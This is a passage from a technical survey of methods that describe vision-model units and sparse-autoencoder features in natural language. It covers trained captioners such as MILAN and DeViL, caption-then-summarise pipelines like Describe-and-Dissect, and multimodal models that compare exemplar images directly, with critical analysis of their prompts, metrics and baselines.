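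| Luong attention only | 0.437 | 0.352 | 0.546 | 0.478 |
| Self-attention only | 0.410 | 0.361 | 0.533 | 0.471 |
| MAMI | 0.415 | 0.350 | 0.533 | 0.481 |

MAMI has the best score on the combined data, but Luong attention alone does better on each network separately. The evidence for MAMI is stronger on BLEU, where it scored 17.7 on the combined data and the retrained MILAN scored 14.6. When Fauzulhaq and colleagues instead saved each model when its validation BLEU was highest, the gap shrank, with MAMI at 21.2 and MILAN at 20.1.

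These differences are small compared with the effect of the setup. The retrained MILAN scored 0.403 on AlexNet, while Hernandez and colleagues had reported 0.47 with a different data split and training settings. That gap of almost 0.07 is larger than the difference between the best and worst decoders on AlexNet.

One annotator listed the tops of buildings, windows, the middle of a pizza and a shirt sleeve, among other things, for a unit that MILAN described as "roofs and roofs" and MAMI as "pizza and roofs". For a unit whose images included towers, mountains and a double bed, MILAN wrote "towers" and MAMI wrote "towers and mountains". MAMI improves on MILAN by naming one more thing each time, but it still leaves out most of the annotator's list. The training data also contains few long descriptions for any decoder to learn from. The longest one for ResNet152 has 47 words, but the average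 is about five.

### Starting from a language model: DeViL

MILAN's decoder has to learn English from the annotations. Dani and colleagues avoid this in DeViL by using OPT-125M, a small language model that can already write. They freeze it, freeze the vision model, and train only a transformer that translates between the two. This translator turns image features into ten vectors, p̂_1 to p̂_10, which take the place of a written prompt. The language model then continues from them:

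log p(d | image features) = Σ_t log p_LM(w_t | p̂_1, …, p̂_10, w_1, …, w_{t−1})

DeViL picks the most probable word at each step and makes no correction for p(d).

In its main form, DeViL describes a layer's features at one location in one image. For a photograph of a pizza, it generated "pizza on a wooden table" from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 and "a plate of food at the table" from an earlier one. Without random layer dropping during training, its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, falls from about 74 to 5 when it works from a single layer.

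Dani and colleagues trained DeViL on MILANNOTATIONS to describe a unit from features pooled over its 15 masked images. They repeated the 13 tests that Hernandez and colleagues had run within and between networks. With the same ResNet101 encoder, DeViL averaged a BERTScore of 0.384 and MILAN averaged 0.362. DeViL scored higher on ten tests, lower on one, and the same on two. Its largest gain was on held-out units of the ResNet152 trained on Places365, where it scored 0.37 and MILAN scored 0.28.

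Since the encoder was the same, the improvement probably comes from the pretrained language model and the translator. ClipCap, an existing captioner with a similar design, averaged 0.381 when Dani and colleagues trained it on the same data, so DeViL's own additions contributed little to this score. They helped more on other measures, such as CIDEr, where DeViL scored 33.7 and ClipCap 25.1.

DeViL also produced the description "people and stadiums" for a unit from one of MILAN's published failures. This is apparently the crowd unit that MILAN had labelled "athletes", and the new description is better but still includes the surroundings.

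The two ideas could naturally be combined by ranking DeViL's candidates by weighted PMI. The mutual-information step raised MILAN's scores by about 0.05 on average in the four-network comparison, more than twice DeViL's average gain. But a pretrained language model may leave less room for improvement, and the two gains were measured on different tests.

When trained on web captions, DeViL often fails to name specific things such as dog breeds. Dani and colleagues show that the vision model could identify a Staffordshire terrier that DeViL called only a dog, so DeViL lost the information when it described the features. They suspect that the captions rarely mentioned breeds.

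### Trained captioners in 2025 and 2026

Researchers seem to have largely stopped training captioners for vision units. No new captioner trained on MILANNOTATIONS appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Recent methods instead use models that can already describe images. *NeurFlow* (2025) prompts a multimodal model to find the shared features in a set of similar images, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gets candidate labels by prompting vision-language models of up to 38 billion parameters.

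The main reason is probably convenience. These models have learned from far more images and text than any set of unit descriptions could supply, and researchers can switch to a better model when one comes out without paying annotators or retraining anything. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) list MILAN's need for a labelled dataset as a drawback and leave MILAN out of their comparison of methods.

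They also object that descriptions from captioners like MILAN are too specific and miss broad concepts. Bai and colleagues had complained of the opposite, that MILAN's descriptions are very generic. Both complaints have some basis, since "noodle dishes" is too narrow for its unit and "similar color patterns" is too vague. Raising λ makes descriptions more specific and lowering it makes them vaguer, so no single value can fix both problems.

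The mutual-information objective has outlasted the captioner. According to *CoSy*, CLIP-Dissect chooses labels from its list by a soft version of weighted PMI. Zaigrajew and colleagues still use CLIP-Dissect as a baseline for their own method.

Training a model to describe another model's internals has become more common outside this area. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about other language models' activations, which replace some of the words in the prompt. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) extend this to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They say that such open-ended methods are still largely unexplored for vision models.

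Their describer is an 8-billion-parameter language model with a small network that compresses a whole layer's activations into 64 vectors. It was trained on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs that a vision-language model wrote about generated images, about 40 times the number of descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS. At step 6 of the 28 steps that generate an image, when the picture is still blurred, it could often answer questions about the finished image, and it was more accurate than a vision-language model shown the image decoded at that step.

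Yamamoto and colleagues also tested the describer with no activations and with activations from the wrong image. Accuracy was low in both cases, so the answers didn't come mainly from guessing what pictures usually contain. MILAN's p(d) serves a similar purpose, since it measures how probable a description is without the evidence.

This approach does not depend on top images, because the describer takes the activations themselves as input. It can predict that the image being generated will contain a dark green letter, but it cannot describe what a particular unit responds to across many images. That would need training examples that pair single units with correct descriptions, which are as hard to obtain as they were for MILAN.

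## Captioning each image and summarising the captions with a language model

A captioner trained on ordinary photographs can help describe units without new training data. It captions each exemplar, and a language model then infers from the captions what the exemplars share. The language model receives only the captions, so it can't use anything they leave out.

### Picking one caption for a whole cluster

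Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, captioned clusters of images, not the top images of single units. They took two networks that had learned from ImageNet without labels, SeLa and MoCo, and used each to sort the images into 3,000 clusters. An existing captioner, trained on Conceptual Captions, wrote a sentence for every image, and a sentence encoder turned the sentences into vectors. The description of a cluster is whichever of its own captions s minimises

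(mean distance from s to the cluster's other captions) − (mean distance from s to other clusters' captions)

where the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose "a close-up of an object" has a mean distance of 0.30 to the captions in its own cluster and 0.45 to the rest, while "a leopard in the snow" has 0.35 and 0.85. The vague caption scores −0.15 and the leopard caption −0.50, so the leopard caption wins, even though it is slightly further from its neighbours. Subtracting the distance to other clusters penalises generic text, much as MILAN does by subtracting part of log p(d).

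Laina and colleagues tested this by searching the web for images that matched each description. SeLa ranked an image found with a cluster's own description above one found with another cluster's description 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% when they dropped the second term. They also showed people a description and two images, and asked which image belonged to the cluster. For clusters whose images nearly all had the same ImageNet label, people chose correctly 97.3% of the time with the automatic descriptions and almost 99% with descriptions written by hand. These results are good, but the test was fairly easy because they chose the wrong image at random from outside the cluster, so "a dog" would often be enough to identify a cluster of one breed.

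The captions were less useful for distinguishing similar categories or describing textures and patterns. SeLa's 3,000 clusters received only 2,136 different descriptions, and the most repeated ones belonged to clusters of similar categories, such as dog breeds or kinds of insects. For a cluster that seemed to be about felt material, the method chose a caption about a tennis ball, and for one about black circles, a caption about a cup of coffee. Laina and colleagues blame the captioners' training data, in which descriptions of textures and patterns are rare. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* also criticises these captions because they "miss low-level visual commonalities".

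A better captioner would solve only part of this problem, because the method has to reuse one of the existing captions. If the images show a tennis ball, a hat and a billiard table, each caption may mention felt, but it will still mainly describe one object without identifying felt as what the images share.

### How Describe-and-Dissect writes a label

Describe-and-Dissect, the pipeline of Bai and colleagues, uses a language model to write new text describing a unit. BLIP, an existing captioner, first writes one sentence for each of the images that activate the unit most, some of which are crops of active regions. GPT-3.5 Turbo then does two jobs, each with its own prompt.

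Each simplifying prompt gives the language model one caption and an instruction to write a short label that "deletes any unnecessary details". BLIP's captions often include details unrelated to the unit, and some repeat a nonsensical phrase over and over.

The language model receives the whole set of captions in a prompt and has to summarise them with a label of one to five words. The label should represent "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities between the captions and should not simply repeat one of them. The prompt also includes two worked examples, each with five captions and a person's answer.

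This produces five candidate labels for each unit. The prompt is worded to produce a single label, so the five presumably come from running it several times. A later step selects among them by generating images from each label and running those images through the network.

The output varies from run to run. In one experiment on a network for aerial photographs, Bai and colleagues found that 59% of the units in one layer had descriptions that resembled no other unit's. In another experiment, the figure for the same layer was 51%. They attributed such differences to the language model.

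### From five captions to "red-themed scenes"

One worked example in the prompt has the answer "red-themed scenes". The table gives that example's five captions in shortened form, each with two invented examples of how the simplifying prompt might reduce it.

| Caption | Simplified, colour kept | Simplified, colour lost |
|---|---|---|
| A girl sitting in a red tractor with a word on the front | girl in red tractor | girl on tractor |
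| A toy car on a red ottoman in a playroom | toy car on red ottoman | toy car in playroom |
| A red dress with silver studs and a silver belt | red dress | studded dress |
| A red Chevrolet Camaro at a car show | red sports car | car show |
| A red spool of cable with the word "red" on it | red cable spool | cable spool |

A language model should easily produce "red" from the middle column, but at best something like "vehicles and objects" from the right-hand column. The simplifying prompt works on one caption at a time, so nothing in the language model's input shows that the colour is the detail to keep. If each simplified caption independently kept the word "red" with a probability of 70%, all five would keep it only 17% of the time, but at least three would keep it 84% of the time. A summary that has to fit only "most, not necessarily all" of the captions can therefore still include "red"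 when simplification removes the word from one or two of them.

The other instructions also affect the answer. The ban on repeating a description rules out "red Chevrolet Camaro", which fits only one of the five images. The five-word limit stops the language model from listing tractors, ottomans, dresses, cars and spools, and pushes it towards the property they share. But the limit also excludes some good descriptions, such as "two of the same object next to each other".

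Allowing exceptions can also leave out something the unit responds to, as the other worked example shows. Four of its captions describe plain or patterned backgrounds, one of them made of linen, and the fifth describes a white windmill with a red door. The answer is "multicolored textiles". Leaving out the windmill is correct if BLIP mistook a patterned cloth for one, but not if the unit does respond to windmills. The language model can't check which is true because it has no access to the image.

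The worked examples may also influence the wording of the labels. Bai and colleagues show labels for 14 randomly chosen units from the first two layers of a ResNet-50, with CIFAR-100 as the probe dataset. Seven of the 14 contain the suffix "-themed", as in "dark-themed imagery" and "blue-themed designs". The language model might produce this expression anyway, but it probably copied the example. Words like "scenes" and "imagery" are misleading for early units because they suggest whole pictures, while these units have small receptive fields.

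### What changes when a component is replaced

Bai and colleagues replaced parts of the pipeline one at a time. For some of these tests they used the last layer of a ResNet-50, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class and the class name is the correct answer. They scored each label by its similarity to the class name, using the same three measures of text similarity as in their test on human annotations.

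| Source of captions | Summariser | Units | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 | 0.7598 | 0.4588 | 0.8286 |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 | 0.7583 | 0.4465 | 0.8262 |
| BLIP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 | 0.6377 | 0.1403 | 0.8172 |
| BLIP | GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 0.7607 | 0.4506 | 0.8340 |
| BLIP | LLaMA 2 | 26 | 0.7407 | 0.4726 | 0.8105 |

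**Words instead of sentences.** In the second row, each image gets the word that CLIP matches to it best from a list of 20,000 common English words. The scores barely change, which isn't surprising because each of these units detects a nameable class, and a noun is enough to describe it. Bai and colleagues say that single words limit the descriptions much more in earlier layers. This is plausible, but they support it only with examples, not scores, so the advantage of full captions is least certain in those layers, where units need them most.

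**Other language models.** GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 score far higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the last three rows, but this may be partly because the GPT-3.5 baseline did much worse on these 26 units than on the whole layer. Its mpnet similarity was 0.14 on these units and 0.46 on the whole layer, where even MILAN averaged 0.28.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.32 between the 26 units' average and the layer's. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, which would be large for a measure that mostly runs from 0 to 1, the average of 26 random units would fall within about 0.12 of the layer's average 95% of the time. Either the 26 units were unusual or something went wrong in the baseline run. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 scored about as well on the 26 units as GPT-3.5 Turbo did on all 1,000, so the test is weak evidence that a better language model helps. LLaMA 2's BERTScore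 is also lower than the baseline's, although Bai and colleagues say that the other models improve every measure.

Without the summariser, the BLIP captions themselves serve as the candidates, and a unit for the colour orange becomes "pile of oranges". That label fits one of the unit's images but misses what they share, a weakness also found in the method of Laina and colleagues. The example makes a good case for a summariser, but the test removes both prompts at once, so it doesn't show whether simplifying the captions first helps. A capable language model may well find what long captions share without that step, and skipping it would avoid the risk of losing the colour before the captions are summarised.

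When Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP with BLIP-2 for 50 units in each of four layers, the new labels had an average CLIP similarity of 0.87 to the old ones. They conclude that the choice of captioner makes little difference. The similarity is above the 0.81 that they elsewhere treat as a sign that two labels mean the same thing, but unrelated short labels also score high on this measure. Similar labels could also both be wrong, because both captioners learned largely to describe objects and scenes and could easily make the same omissions. For some early-layer units, BLIP-2 missed simple visual properties that the older BLIP had captured.

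### Naming masked regions before summarising

Liao and colleagues use newer models and give them more detailed instructions. For each SAE feature, Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, receives ten exemplars one at a time. Each time, it gets the original image for reference and a copy that shows only the active region, and it names what is in that region. Qwen3-30B, a language model, then reads the ten descriptions and writes a short phrase describing what they have in common.

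The pipeline splits the work between a vision-language model and a language model because recognising a fragment and comparing ten fragments are both hard, and a single model given both jobs produced a description for far fewer features. Unlike Describe-and-Dissect, the pipeline can also return no description. The vision-language model should reply "Unable to produce descriptions" if the region is empty or consists of a few scattered spots. The language model may ignore up to two descriptions that don't fit, and should answer "no common characteristic" if it finds no clear theme or if more than half of the descriptions are failures.

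It is better not to force the language model to name a theme. Bai and colleagues report that their method falls back on labels like "patterned items" when a unit has no clear theme, and a reader could easily mistake such a label for a finding.

The rules still allow a description to rest on very little. In one of the worked examples in the prompt, the ten descriptions are:

- two close-ups of a human eye
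- two surprised faces with wide eyes
- part of a giraffe's leg
- a mass of dry straw
- four failures

The answer is "human eye with expressive features", which fits four of the ten descriptions. Read literally, the rules would accept an answer that fits only three, because they allow up to five failures and two exceptions. Another worked example has six failures, and its answer is "no common characteristic", although three of the four usable descriptions mention written words. If the vision-language model had recognised writing in one more image, the answer could have been "text", so the result depends heavily on how often the model recognises a fragment.

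Anyone who publishes descriptions made this way could report the count beside each one. "Human eye (4 of 10)" is much more informative than the phrase alone, and the pipeline already has the numbers.

The instructions can also cause the vision-language model to omit information it has. Liao and colleagues trained their SAE on text as well as images, and one feature responds to text that mentions Big Ben. Its description from images is "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire", which is accurate but fits many other towers. The model may not have recognised Big Ben from a masked fragment, or it may have recognised the tower and left out the name because the prompt tells it to avoid interpretation and simply state what it sees.

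### Captions paired with activation values

These pipelines caption only places where the unit fired strongly, but Chiaburu and colleagues also include places where it didn't. They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and caption every cell with LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model. They average the SAE feature's activation over each cell and convert the average to a whole number from 0 to 10. A language model from the Gemma family then takes the 80 pairs of captions and activations from five top images and generates a one-sentence description of what makes the feature fire.

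This helps with the colour problem in the "red-themed scenes" example. If red cells score 8 and blue cells in the same pictures score 1, the scores are direct evidence that the colour matters. If all the cells score about 8, the language model should base its description on something other than colour.

Here are five of the 80 pairs for one feature of the image encoder DINO on bird photographs:

| What the caption describes | Activation |
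|---|---|
| Green grass | 5 |
| Blue sky with white clouds | 6 |
| A bird's wing | 3 |
| Brown, black and white feathers | 3 |
| A curled green leaf with visible veins | 6 |

The language model's summary was that the feature responds to green vegetation, particularly the textures, veins and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. But the sky scored as high as the leaf and higher than the grass. These five cells fit "the background behind a bird" better than "green vegetation", although a cell showing water in another image scored only 2, which counts against the background reading. The other 75 pairs may support the vegetation reading, and in a transformer a patch of sky can have a high activation because of leaves elsewhere in the image. Still, the summary was unqualified and omitted the sky, a clear exception in the language model's data.

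The captions carry information about what makes the features fire. In one setup, Chiaburu and colleagues had their best language model use its own explanations to predict activations on other images. The average correlation was 0.35, and it fell to about −0.01 when they shuffled the captions. Shuffling disrupts both the explanation and the prediction, so this control tests the captions more than the explanations written from them.

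The method also handles relations between objects poorly. For the unit that responds to grass near animals, the cells with grass would score high and the cells with cows might score low, which could lead a language model to rule cows out. To find the right answer, the model would need to use the fact that every image with active grass also contains a cow, and the five top images still include no empty lawns for comparison. The prompt numbers the cells but doesn't indicate that the numbers are grid positions, so the model would have to guess which cells are neighbours.

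### What goes missing between image and text

The summariser can't recover what the captions omit. In information theory this is the data processing inequality. If the description depends on the images only through the captions, then

I(images; description) ≤ I(images; captions)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another. A language model can guess at something missing, and it may guess well, but the guess comes from its general knowledge and not from the exemplars.

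A captioner may detect a texture or pattern but describe the object instead, so the label can miss what the unit responds to. Bai and colleagues report one such failure in a late-layer unit that seems to respond to patterns of lines. The lines occur in branches and other natural things, so the captions name those things and the label does not mention lines. The tennis ball and cup of coffee examples show the same kind of error.

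Captions rarely describe where something is in the image, how large it is or how sharply it stands out. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably can't detect purely visual properties such as contrast or spatial layout.

Captions can miss fine distinctions. If a unit responds only to one dark shade of red, five captions may all use just the word "red". The summary will then be "red", which is true of every exemplar but much too broad.

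Captions can contain things that aren't in the image, like the repeated phrases that BLIP sometimes produces. If the exemplars are similar, the captioner may make the same mistake about several of them, and the language model would report the mistake as their common theme.

More exemplars won't fix the omissions. Suppose every exemplar has a rough texture, but the captioner mentions it only 20% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of the exemplars happen to show an animal, which the captioner mentions 95% of the time, so that 57% of the captions mention an animal. The table gives the chance that more than half of the captions mention each one:

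| | 10 captions | 50 captions |
|---|---|---|
| Rough texture (in every exemplar) | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| Animal (in 60% of exemplars) | 56% | About 80% |

A summariser that follows the majority is therefore more likely to give the wrong answer with 50 captions than with 10. A language model doesn't follow the majority this strictly, and its summary might reflect two mentions of rough texture among ten captions. But instructing it to represent most of the captions makes it more likely to name the animal.

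One remedy is to compare the captions with those of random images. If 1% of random images' captions mention a rough texture and 40% mention an animal, the texture is 20 times as common in the unit's captions as in the random ones, while the animal is only 1.4 times as common. Laina and colleagues make a similar comparison by subtracting the distance to other clusters, but Describe-and-Dissect's summarising prompt includes no captions from other images. Adding some would take little work, but the comparison would need more than ten exemplars, because two mentions can easily be a coincidence when there are thousands of possible words.

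Captions sometimes capture fine distinctions. SeLa had separate clusters for indoor and beach volleyball, which ImageNet's labels don't distinguish, and the captions Laina and colleagues chose reflected the difference. Chiaburu and colleagues also gave people the language model's task for two features, but showed them the images instead of captions. The language model predicted activations better than the average participant, with correlations of 0.66 against 0.51 for a branch feature and 0.88 against 0.63 for a water feature. So captions can hold enough information when the concept has an everyday name. When a label is wrong, people can also read the captions to see whether the captioner or the summariser left out the property.

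### Whether newer captioners and prompts reduce the loss

The comparison between BLIP and BLIP-2 suggests that a newer captioner isn't necessarily better at this. Changing the captioner's instructions may help more. Chiaburu and colleagues ask LLaVA to describe the texture, shapes and colours in each cell and to focus on visual details. The caption for the leaf mentions its veins, rough surface and curl, whereas an ordinary captioner would probably have written something like "a green leaf on a branch".

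Asking for texture creates a problem, because nearly every caption then mentions it. All three explanations that Chiaburu and colleagues print in full, for vegetation, branches and water, describe the feature as responding to textures. This may be true, or the word may have entered the captions from the prompt. The activation values should help to separate the two possibilities, since a texture that appears equally often in active and inactive cells can't be what drives the feature. But the grid limits how much detail the captions can give, because each cell covers a sixteenth of the image and may cut an object in half or combine two objects. Chiaburu and colleagues call captioning a possible form of "lossy compression", and they find that most of the common words in their explanations are rather generic.

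They also tried six Gemma models of different sizes as the language model, keeping the captions the same:

| Language model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2 billion parameters | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4, 4 billion | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 0.33 |

The scores improve little once the language model exceeds 4 billion parameters, which suggests that something else limits them. The captions are an obvious candidate. The features themselves are another, since no sentence can predict the activations of a feature that follows no clear pattern.

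Captioners that describe chosen regions of an image could remove some of the grid's limits. Chiaburu and colleagues mention Describe Anything, which describes a marked region in the context of the whole image, and Patch-ioner, which can caption several separate areas together. Such a captioner could describe the grass and still mention the cow beside it.

It is unclear how much any of this improves the descriptions, because Bai and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and Chiaburu and colleagues each use a different captioning prompt or none, on different units, and none tests a second prompt on the same units. Such a test would be easy on early layers, where the loss seems greatest. Position and exact shade would probably remain difficult even with the best prompt, because a caption that recorded them for every object would bury the shared property in detail. Chiaburu and colleagues point out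 that the latest vision-language models could compare the images directly, without captions.

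## Showing all the images to a vision-language model at once

A vision-language model can take several images in one prompt, so a single step can replace captioning and summarising. Researchers give it the exemplars, usually masked or highlighted, and instruct it to name what they have in common.

The main advantage is that the model can compare the images themselves instead of their captions. A captioner has to choose what to mention about a tennis ball without access to the other pictures, which show a hat and a billiard table. With all three in one prompt, the model can identify felt as what these different objects have in common. It can also use details that captions usually leave out, such as an exact shade or a position in the frame. InternVL3-14B, one of the models that Ferrando and colleagues used, turns each image into 256 tokens, each a long list of numbers, while a caption might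 have 15 words.

The drawback is that the model has to do several hard things at once: recognise fragments surrounded by black, ignore patches that are active by accident, compare five or ten images, and find a phrase that is neither too narrow nor too broad. If the description is wrong, a reader can't tell which step failed, because the model gives only the final phrase. With separate captions, the reader could see, for example, that four of ten mention an eye. Asking the model for a short note on each image before the common description would provide some of this information.

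### A full pipeline for a multimodal model

Zhang and colleagues present their pipeline as the first to interpret a multimodal model's features automatically. They trained their SAE on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, with about 779,000 samples from the model's fine-tuning data. Doubling the number of features from 2¹⁷ to 2¹⁸ didn't reduce the training loss, so they kept the smaller number. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, a related model nine times as large, describes each feature from the five masked images.

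The prompt tells the model it is a "meticulous AI researcher" studying a neuron. The model should briefly describe only the highlighted regions, and reply "Unable to produce descriptions" if there is no meaningful pattern or only a few scattered spots. It should state what is visible without interpreting it, but one of the two examples of a plain statement is "actions related to joy or happiness", which is surely an interpretation.

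That example matters because a model with "happiness" in its prompt may be more likely to produce that word, and happiness is one of the concepts the paper later studies. To find emotion features, Zhang and colleagues chose an image expressing an emotion, ran the pipeline on the 30 to 100 features the image activated most, and picked the relevant ones by hand. But they do have separate evidence for the happiness feature. LLaVA normally answered that it had no emotions, but it expressed happiness when they forced the feature to a high value.

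They evaluated the descriptions on a subset of 5,000 features:

1. A small language model shortened each description, for example from "The feature activates on the train tracks ..." to "Train tracks". A larger one sorted the descriptions into six types.
2. Grounding DINO and SAM together outlined the named thing in the same five images, for the IoU with the active region.
3. CLIP measured the similarity between the description and the images.
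4. GPT-4o judged for 600 cases whether the description was consistent with the highlighted region. Two human experts did the same for 60.

| Type of description | IoU | CLIP similarity, own images | CLIP similarity, random images | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 70% |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 85% |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 60% |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 95% |
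| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 80% |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 60% |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 75% |

The CLIP similarity of a colour description is only 0.7 higher for the feature's own images than for random ones. For object descriptions, the difference is 5.8. The colour difference is probably small partly because colours such as blue appear in many random photographs, but it is still little evidence that the colour descriptions are right.

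GPT-4o accepted 89% of the descriptions overall, so it was more lenient than the experts. The gap was largest for parts (90% against 60%) and colours (92% against 60%). The experts' figures seem to rest on ten features per type, so they are rough. Neither test seems to have included descriptions taken from other features, which would have shown how often the judges accept wrong descriptions.

The random-image baseline, with an IoU of 0.005, is easy to beat. The average feature is active on only about one patch per image, so in a random image its active region is tiny or empty. The thing the description names is usually absent too, so the IoU will be close to zero whether or not the description is good. A harder baseline would keep the feature's own five images but use another feature's description.

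Zhang and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on layers 8, 25 and 32 and analysed 100 features. The IoU was 0.30, 0.31 and 0.40 respectively, and they conclude that descriptions improve with depth. However, a different SAE on layer 25 scored 0.20 in the main evaluation. The gap between the two layer 25 scores is as large as the gap between layers 8 and 32.

### Features left without a description

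Letting the model decline to describe a feature is sensible, but it can raise the average score without improving any description. Suppose half the features would get descriptions with an IoU of 0.30 and the other half would get 0.10. If the model describes them all, the average is 0.20. If it declines the second half and the researchers leave those features out, the average is 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 5,000 features got no description, or whether the averages include those features. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, applied the same method to the first 5,000 features and got visual descriptions for only 1,391 (28%). They used a different selection of images, so Zhang and colleagues' number may differ.

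The averages probably leave out the other features. The prompt for sorting descriptions offers six types, and neither it nor the published table has a category for refusals. The size of the scores also suggests this. If 72% of the features had counted as zero, the remaining 28% would need an average IoU of about 0.72 to bring the overall average to 0.20, which is implausibly high for such coarse regions. If the 0.20 covers only described features and the 28% applies, counting the rest as zero would lower the average to about 0.06.

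A score of zero would be too harsh for many of the features without a description. Some may respond to things missing from the probe images, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misclassified some features as inactive for this reason. Others may respond to several unrelated things, or mainly to text. But an average IoU means little unless it is reported with the share of features that have a description.

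### Adding the text that came with the images

The SAE sits in the part of LLaVA that processes both images and words, so its features can respond to either. Zhang and colleagues found a feature that responds to chairs in images, and forcing it to a high value made LLaVA tell a story about a chairman. Showing a describer only pictures cannot reveal that connection.

Lanza and colleagues therefore also give the model the question and answer that accompany each image in the training data. They let it use this text "marginally" to refine what it finds in the highlighted regions, and it can answer "No visual concept". In response to a separate prompt, the model describes the text that activates the feature most. If the two descriptions are similar enough, Lanza and colleagues count the feature as multimodal. They classified 470 of the 5,000 features as visual, 132 as multimodal and 2,291 as textual.

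To measure the quality of the descriptions, the researchers ranked all of them by CLIP similarity to each feature's images. The feature's own description ranked first for 45% of features, up from 15% with the original prompt, and in the top five for 79%, up from 31%.

These gains look large, but selection may account for much of them:

| | Original prompt | With question and answer |
|---|---|---|
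| Visual or multimodal descriptions | 1,391 | 602 |
| Own description ranks first | 15%, about 209 | 45%, about 271 |
| Own description in the top five | 31%, about 431 | 79%, about 476 |

The number of well-matched descriptions rises only modestly, while the total number of descriptions falls by more than half. These counts are based on the assumption that the percentages cover all 602 descriptions. If each method's descriptions were ranked only against one another, it was also easier to rank first among 602 than among 1,391.

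Lanza and colleagues also filtered the descriptions. When a feature's visual and textual descriptions disagreed, they kept the one that fitted its own data better, which would remove some weak visual descriptions. The original method had no such step. The two methods scored nearly the same, 20.8 and 22.0, on a second measure, the CLIP score for the broad category of each description. The added text may well help, but comparing the two prompts on features that both describe would test this better.

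### How the prompts differ

Most of the prompts in recent papers use about five images, but they differ in how they present the activations and in which answers they allow:

| Work | Images | Active region | Activation values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | Rest blacked out | None | Short description or refusal |
| Lanza and colleagues | 5, with text | Rest blacked out | None | Short concept or refusal |
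| Xu and colleagues | 5, with text | Patches dimmed according to activation | 0 to 10, for words only | One sentence |
| Batra and colleagues | Up to 5, with text | Unmarked, or attention heatmap | None | One lower-case sentence |
| Ferrando and colleagues | 5 | Rest blacked out, or heatmap | None | Short description |

Two other papers use simpler requests. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to summarise "one common visual pattern that is possessed by all the instances" and put the summary in square brackets. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a multimodal model a feature's top ten images to get a list of words for the feature, which they needed for steering experiments.

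Xu and colleagues tell GPT-4o that each neuron "looks for some particular thing", Batra and colleagues forbid hedging, and the prompt for Claude requires a pattern that fits every instance. None of these three prompts lets the model report that there is no pattern, so even a random set of images will probably get a confident description. Researchers could measure this by running random sets through the same prompt and counting how many get a description. Even people sometimes found a pattern in random sentences for BERT neurons, and a model told to find one would presumably do so more often.

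Batra and colleagues' model completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...", with results such as "facing direction relations" and "beside or next to relations between objects". Some of the samples come from VSR, a dataset that pairs images with statements about where things are, so the relation may appear in the text. The model could then produce the right answer without using the image. Running the prompt once with the text alone would show how much the images contribute.

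Xu and colleagues vary the brightness of each patch with its activation to show how strongly each part activates the unit, whereas a black mask only separates active patches from inactive ones. In one of their examples, the five original pictures all show indoor scenes, and GPT-4o described them as "things related to indoor settings or rooms". With the dimmed versions, its description was "things related to lamps". The example is convincing, but it doesn't establish that dimming helps in general.

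Xu and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o the activation of every patch. They converted the images into codes with VQ-GAN, a model that compresses pictures, and listed each code with its activation. This failed, and they think GPT-4o would have needed far more examples to learn what the codes mean. Chiaburu and colleagues avoid the problem by putting the activations next to captions. A simpler option for images would be to give one activation per picture, which would show whether the fifth image activates the unit nearly as much as the first.

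Xu and colleagues' prompt gives GPT-4o eight worked examples before the neuron it has to describe. The examples show the model what dimmed patches mean and what a good answer looks like, but they may also influence its wording and the kind of concept it names, as the "red-themed scenes" example probably did for Describe-and-Dissect.

### Strengthening the feature while the model looks

Ferrando and colleagues indicate the relevant property by steering the describer while it processes the five top images, as they did with the blank image. This should make the feature's concept more prominent than anything else in the pictures.

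To score the descriptions, they had an image generator draw pictures from each one, and computed the AUROC of the feature's activation on these pictures against random photographs:

| Describer and marking | Images only | Images with the feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, black masks | 0.723 | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| InternVL3, black masks | 0.768 | 0.823 |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 0.775 | 0.833 |

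The gains are consistent, but strengthening the feature did little to stop the models from naming animals when the feature responded to the background. Among the 300 features selected for this problem, the number of animal descriptions with heatmaps fell only from 125 to 116 for Gemma 3 and from 125 to 117 for InternVL3. With black masks, it fell from 23 to 12 for Gemma 3 and from 19 to 13 for InternVL3.

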